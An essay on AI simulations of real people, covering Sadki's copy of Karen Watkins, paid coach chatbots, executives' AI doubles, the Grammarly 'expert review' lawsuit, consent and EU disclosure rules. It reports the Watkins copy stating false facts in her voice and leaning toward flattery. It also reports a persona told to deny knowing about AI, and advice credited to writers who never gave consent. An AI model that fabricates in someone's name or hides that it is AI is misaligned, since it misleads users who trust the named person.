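Experiments on how much a known name adds to trust in AI advice are hard to find. Cheng and colleagues compared replies credited to a person with replies credited to an AI, but the person was unnamed. In *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) call for research on how users react to different labels for simulations. A good experiment would show people who know Margit the same advice, some of it wrong, labelled as coming from her, from a simulation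 of her or from an ordinary chatbot. If her name increased how often they followed good and bad advice by the same amount, it would be raising their trust without helping them tell good advice from bad.

### A copy of Karen Watkins

*Be careful, Karen*, an August 2026 report by Reda Sadki, is the most detailed account of borrowed authority going wrong. Sadki had built a copy of Karen Watkins, a scholar of how adults learn at work who is president of the board of Sadki's foundation and has been Sadki's mentor since 2016. Building it took three hours and drew on private calls, board minutes, letters and messages. The copy was an agent that searched the foundation's files, opened documents and decided when to stop looking before it answered.

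The copy's first answer contained four false statements. It credited a role in the foundation with authority the role doesn't have, said that a meeting had not happened, misdescribed an arrangement, and reported finding no trace of a figure the foundation had recorded weeks earlier. It also expressed regret about a six-month silence between Sadki and Watkins, who had spoken nine hours before. Sadki found the cause in ten minutes. The copy had searched working notes, a task list and a few strategy papers, but had never opened the folder of meeting records, which held the answers to three of the six questions it had written for itself.

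At 8:54 p.m. the copy also apologised, in the tone Watkins uses when she takes responsibility, for not yet signing a document that Watkins had signed four weeks earlier. Sadki blames the error on the unopened folder in one passage and on an out-of-date list of commitments in another. Both may have contributed, since the meeting records in the folder could have corrected the list. Sadki noticed the error because of already knowing about the signature. A newer colleague would probably have believed what the copy said in the name of the board's president.

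Later that evening, Sadki asked how to build better relationships with partners. The copy answered that Sadki opens by giving something away and never names the price, citing several partnerships as examples. Sadki replied that it had misread every one, and added, "Be careful, Karen." In one case the person in the room controlled no budget, and in another the foundation wasn't looking for money. The copy had inferred Sadki's intentions from a record of what the partners signed. Sadki concludes that an adviser should ask a person about such a pattern and never present it as a finding. That seems right, but Sadki was both the target of the criticism and its only judge. People can often explain away each instance of a real pattern, and the account doesn't report what the real Watkins thought.

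Sadki then asked the copy ten test questions, each in a new session, and scored the answers on 31 behaviours taken from a study of how Watkins works. On the question about accountability, the copy raised no outstanding commitments. The fault was in the list of commitments, though Sadki first suspected the design. Sadki had filled in the list quickly and marked every row as unchecked, and a rule barred the copy from stating unchecked claims as facts. Sadki checked the rows, corrected two and asked again, using the same model and instructions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score for listening rose from 0.42 to 0.72 and the score for accountability from 0.53 to 0.67. Sadki describes only one run before the correction and one after, so luck may explain part of the rise. But a user who sees only the replies can't easily tell whether a bad answer comes from the copy's judgement or from errors in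 its records.

The copy was also more encouraging than challenging. In an early session it scored 0.56 for encouraging behaviours and 0.39 for behaviours that hold someone to a promise. In all ten answers it scored zero on whether the senior person brings up her own overdue tasks, although several of Watkins's overdue tasks were in the list.

Sadki would have rejected the copy of Watkins if it had failed one particular question out of the ten. In that question, Sadki asked it to write to the rest of the board as Watkins, with her sign-off, saying that she had reviewed a proposal and supported it. Sadki added that Watkins was travelling and would approve it anyway. The copy refused because the board would be reading an approval that Watkins had not given. It suggested what Sadki could send under Sadki's own name, and what Watkins would need to reply quickly.

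The copy's one refusal doesn't show that it would always refuse, but the case illustrates two kinds of authority. People listen to Watkins because she knows a great deal about learning, and a sufficiently accurate copy could pass on some of that knowledge. As president she also has the power to approve proposals, which no copy has, even if it can predict with certainty that she would approve.

### Copies that people sell or lend

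Some people sell access to chatbots that imitate them. According to Gizmodo's *Self-Help Ghouls Are Charging People Absurd Prices to Talk to Impersonator Chatbots*, citing The Wall Street Journal, the dating coach Matthew Hussey charges $39 a month for "Matthew AI", which has had more than a million conversations. The life coach Tony Robbins charges $99 a month for his chatbot. David Ghiyam, a spiritual teacher who charges $15,000 an hour for private coaching, offers his for as little as $1 a month.

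Hussey's copy runs on Delphi, a service McCracken tried out in *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots*. Customers upload their articles, talks and podcasts (17 years of material in Hussey's case), and replies can include links to the items they draw on. To prevent people from copying someone else, Delphi requires customers to send a photo of themselves holding an ID. When McCracken put personal health questions to a physician's copy, it recommended seeing a healthcare provider. McCracken also tested his own copy, trained on more than 5,000 items, and found that old articles about obsolete gadgets were of little use and that it offered no view on current products. A coach's copy may age better, because advice about confidence dates more slowly.

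Executives also let their staff consult AI copies of them. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) reports that Jeremy Allaire, who runs the financial technology company Circle, used Claude to build a copy of himself from interviews, public writing and internal messages. He first used it to draft texts, then opened it to more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him. Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his copy, but they wanted to meet him instead.

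People can confuse the two kinds of authority more easily when the copy is of their employer than when it is of a coach. A customer who asks Matthew AI about a second date gets an opinion, but an employee who asks Allaire's copy whether to postpone a launch could take the answer as permission and then discover that Allaire disagrees. A company could avoid this by telling staff that nothing the copy writes counts as a decision.

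### What the named person has approved

Hussey can approve the material in his copy, its instructions and the answers it gives in tests, but not the answers his customers will get, because those don't exist yet. He couldn't read them all afterwards either, since a million conversations at one minute each would take him more than eight years of full-time work.

He could read a random sample. Suppose he reads 300 conversations and finds no advice he would disown. If a share $p$ of all the conversations contained such advice, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The clean sample is therefore good evidence that the true share is below 1%. But 1% of a million conversations is 10,000, and in each of them someone may have acted on bad advice given under his name.

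Approving a copy is therefore more like hiring an assistant than publishing a book. An employer chooses the assistant, gives him instructions and can dismiss him, but doesn't hear everything he tells customers, whereas an author has accepted every sentence in the book. The spiritual teacher Gabby Bernstein, whose copy costs $199 a year, claims more than this. She told the Journal, "So it's me, it's my message, and only I could control that." Gizmodo objects that she has handed the control to Delphi. She can fairly say that the source material is hers and that she agreed to let software answer from it. A user can check whether she holds a view when the reply links to a passage she wrote, but when the reply extends her views to his marriage, he has only the software's inference. Hussey chose the name "Matthew AI" partly to keep expectations realistic, but a customer who knows that a machine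 writes the replies could still assume that Hussey has checked them.

### The objection to calling it a twin

Annoni and colleagues think that the name "digital twin" misleads people. Engineers use it for a computer model of a machine, such as a turbine, that updates continuously from sensor data and can be tested against the real machine. Applied to a person, the term could imply three claims. The weakest is that the system's output resembles what the person would say, closely enough that people who know them can't tell the difference. A stronger claim is that the system also has the information that makes the person who they are, and acts as one coherent agent at work, at home and among friends. The strongest is that it has experiences like theirs. Annoni and colleagues argue that current systems don't justify even the weakest claim.

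Annoni and colleagues' main evidence on the weakest claim is the Dennett experiment. They overstate its result when they write that experts and blog readers could reliably distinguish the philosopher from the model, since even the experts were wrong about half the time. The comparisons of people with their simulations support the objection better, because most of the simulations predicted individual answers poorly. They also argue that people change while a trained model stays the same. This is a problem for fine-tuned copies, but less so for one like Sadki's, which can read new files as they arrive if it opens the right folder.

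Annoni and colleagues fear that the label "psychological twin" leads people to trust a simulation too much when a lot is at stake. A family deciding about treatment might defer to the patient's "twin" even though they know something relevant that it doesn't. Developers might also work on copying the patient's mannerisms when they should be improving the predictions. They discuss "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" as alternatives, without settling on either. Companies choose names for other reasons. Delphi stopped calling its products "clones" after a brainstorming session with an investor who thought the word sounded a little dystopian. It replaced the word with "digital minds", a friendlier name that implies at least as close a likeness.

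Someone who sells an honest copy could reply that the label matters less than what the product does. If the copy states that it is software, links to its sources and declines questions it shouldn't answer, it can give good advice to people who would otherwise get none. According to The Straits Times, the executive coach Alisa Cohn now refers people who can't afford her fee to her copy as well as to her podcast and book. Hussey says more people want to ask him questions than he could answer in ten lifetimes.

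This is a good reply to anyone who would ban such copies, but it assumes that the advice is good. Conversation counts and favourable reviews don't show that customers made better decisions, and people tend to rate agreeable advice highly. The copy should also be compared with the alternatives available to someone who can't afford the coach, such as her podcast or an ordinary chatbot that searches her published articles. If the ordinary chatbot advises just as well, the customer is paying $39 a month mainly for the name. The name might still be worth something if it makes him follow sensible advice he would otherwise ignore, but it would also make him follow bad advice.

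### Advice in the names of people nobody asked

The clearest dispute over permission arose from "expert review", a feature Grammarly has since withdrawn. The journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name it had used without consent. According to her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), a customer paying $12 a month would see the message "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and comments such as "Lead with personal stake" beside particular passages. Angwin learned about this from another journalist's article.

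The journalist in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026) objects to the advice as well as to the use of her name. She says the edits attributed to her made sentences worse and more complex. According to the complaint, a user who got a bad grade after following them might blame her. The company profits from her reputation, while she bears some of the harm from its mistakes.

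Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, apologised for the launch but called the legal claims baseless, arguing that the feature only credited its sources (Particle News' *Grammarly CEO defends scrapped Expert Review as attribution, not impersonation*). Crediting Angwin makes sense when a program repeats something she wrote, because a reader can look it up, but much less sense when the program works out what she might say about a paragraph she has never seen. A user who sees the words "inspired by" can't tell which has happened.

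The case is based on the right of publicity, which protects people against commercial use of their identity. Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, contrasts it with copyright, which protects creative work against copying. A company could be liable for selling advice under Angwin's name even if it copied none of her writing. The New York statute she relies on requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's name for trade, and California has a similar law. According to Knowing Machines' *Young v. NeoCortext*, a federal judge in California refused in 2023 to dismiss a reality television contestant's claim against a face-swapping app, which suggests that courts will at least consider such claims against AI products.

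### Consent from the living and the dead

A person can know about a copy without having agreed to it. Watkins chatted with hers while Sadki was building it, yet Sadki calls the copy "provisional and unratified". The standard Sadki takes from the ethics literature requires consent for a specific purpose, and the person must be able to withdraw that consent, have the copy deleted, and see and revise the material behind it. Sadki had not yet met this standard. Board minutes and private calls also contain other people's words, and Watkins can't consent on their behalf.

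Consent can also be less free than it looks. The company Sensay plans to make copies of departing employees that stay on as a kind of consultant. An employee who still needs a reference may find it hard to refuse.

The pharmacist does Margit much less harm by using her emails for his own decision than he would by selling her advice. But she wrote them to him, and she might mind him sharing them with a chatbot company, particularly if they mention colleagues or patients. He could take those passages out, or try to reach her and ask both for her permission and for her advice about the job.

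The dead can't agree, object or correct a mistake. Superhuman at first let writers opt out of expert review, but Engadget's *Grammarly has disabled its tool offering generative-AI feedback credited to real writers* (2026) points out that dead writers could not do so. Delphi checks identities, yet it has itself simulated some long-dead figures, including an Abraham Lincoln who greeted McCracken with "How can I help?" Few people will mistake that simulation's answers for Lincoln's own opinions. A simulated grandmother who tells her family to sell the house is more troubling, because her relatives may disagree about what she would have said, and whoever wrote the prompt has had the most influence on the answer. People can settle some of this while they are alive. For example, a woman might let her grandchildren hear her stories from a simulation but forbid it to advise them about money.

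### What the law requires, and who answers for harm

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article, though only the EU Court of Justice's interpretation is binding. The table applies the guidelines to some of the uses described above.

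| Use | What Article 50 requires |
|---|---|
| The pharmacist asks a chatbot to answer as Margit, for himself | Nothing from him, because personal use is outside the Act. The chatbot's provider must make clear that it is AI. |
| A coach sells a text chatbot of herself | The provider must tell users that they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. |
| A realistic video avatar of a chief executive congratulates staff | The company must label it as a deep fake, even though the executive agreed to it. |
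| An executive's AI agent negotiates by email | The agent must disclose that it is AI and whom it acts for. |
| A website publishes an AI-written health article that nobody has reviewed | The publisher must disclose that AI wrote it. |

One notice at the start is usually enough, but the guidelines call for reminders in riskier settings, such as health or financial advice and AI companions. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. Spyscape's instructions told its character that it had never heard of AI language models, so a company that sold a persona with similar instructions could break this rule. Consumer law may also require sellers of virtual coaching services to disclose the AI before the customer signs up. Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on generated text, sound and images, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article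 50 of the AI Act* gives 2 December 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

These rules require that users be told they are talking to a machine, but they don't require a text chatbot to disclose whether the named person agreed to it or how often its answers match that person's. Under the guidelines, labelling an unauthorised copy doesn't make it lawful. That depends on data protection law, which covers only the living, and on laws on personality rights.

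Article 50 also doesn't decide who must compensate someone who follows bad advice. The guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new system if it adds new training data to an existing system and offers it under its own name. A coach's business might therefore have a provider's duties in the EU even though another company built the software. Morally, it seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have prevented. Sadki chose which folders the copy would search. A coach chooses the source material and whether to sell the copy, and on Delphi keeps at least 85% of the proceeds. The software company can test for invented facts and block dangerous topics. Angwin had no control over the advice given under her name, so she shouldn't be held responsible for it.

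Margit is in the same position as Angwin. The pharmacist wrote the description, chose the question and will make the decision. If he tells his manager on Friday, "Margit thinks I should stay," the manager will take it as the opinion of a woman she may know and respect. The manager won't see the chatbot's notice that it is AI, so he has to tell her where the advice came from.
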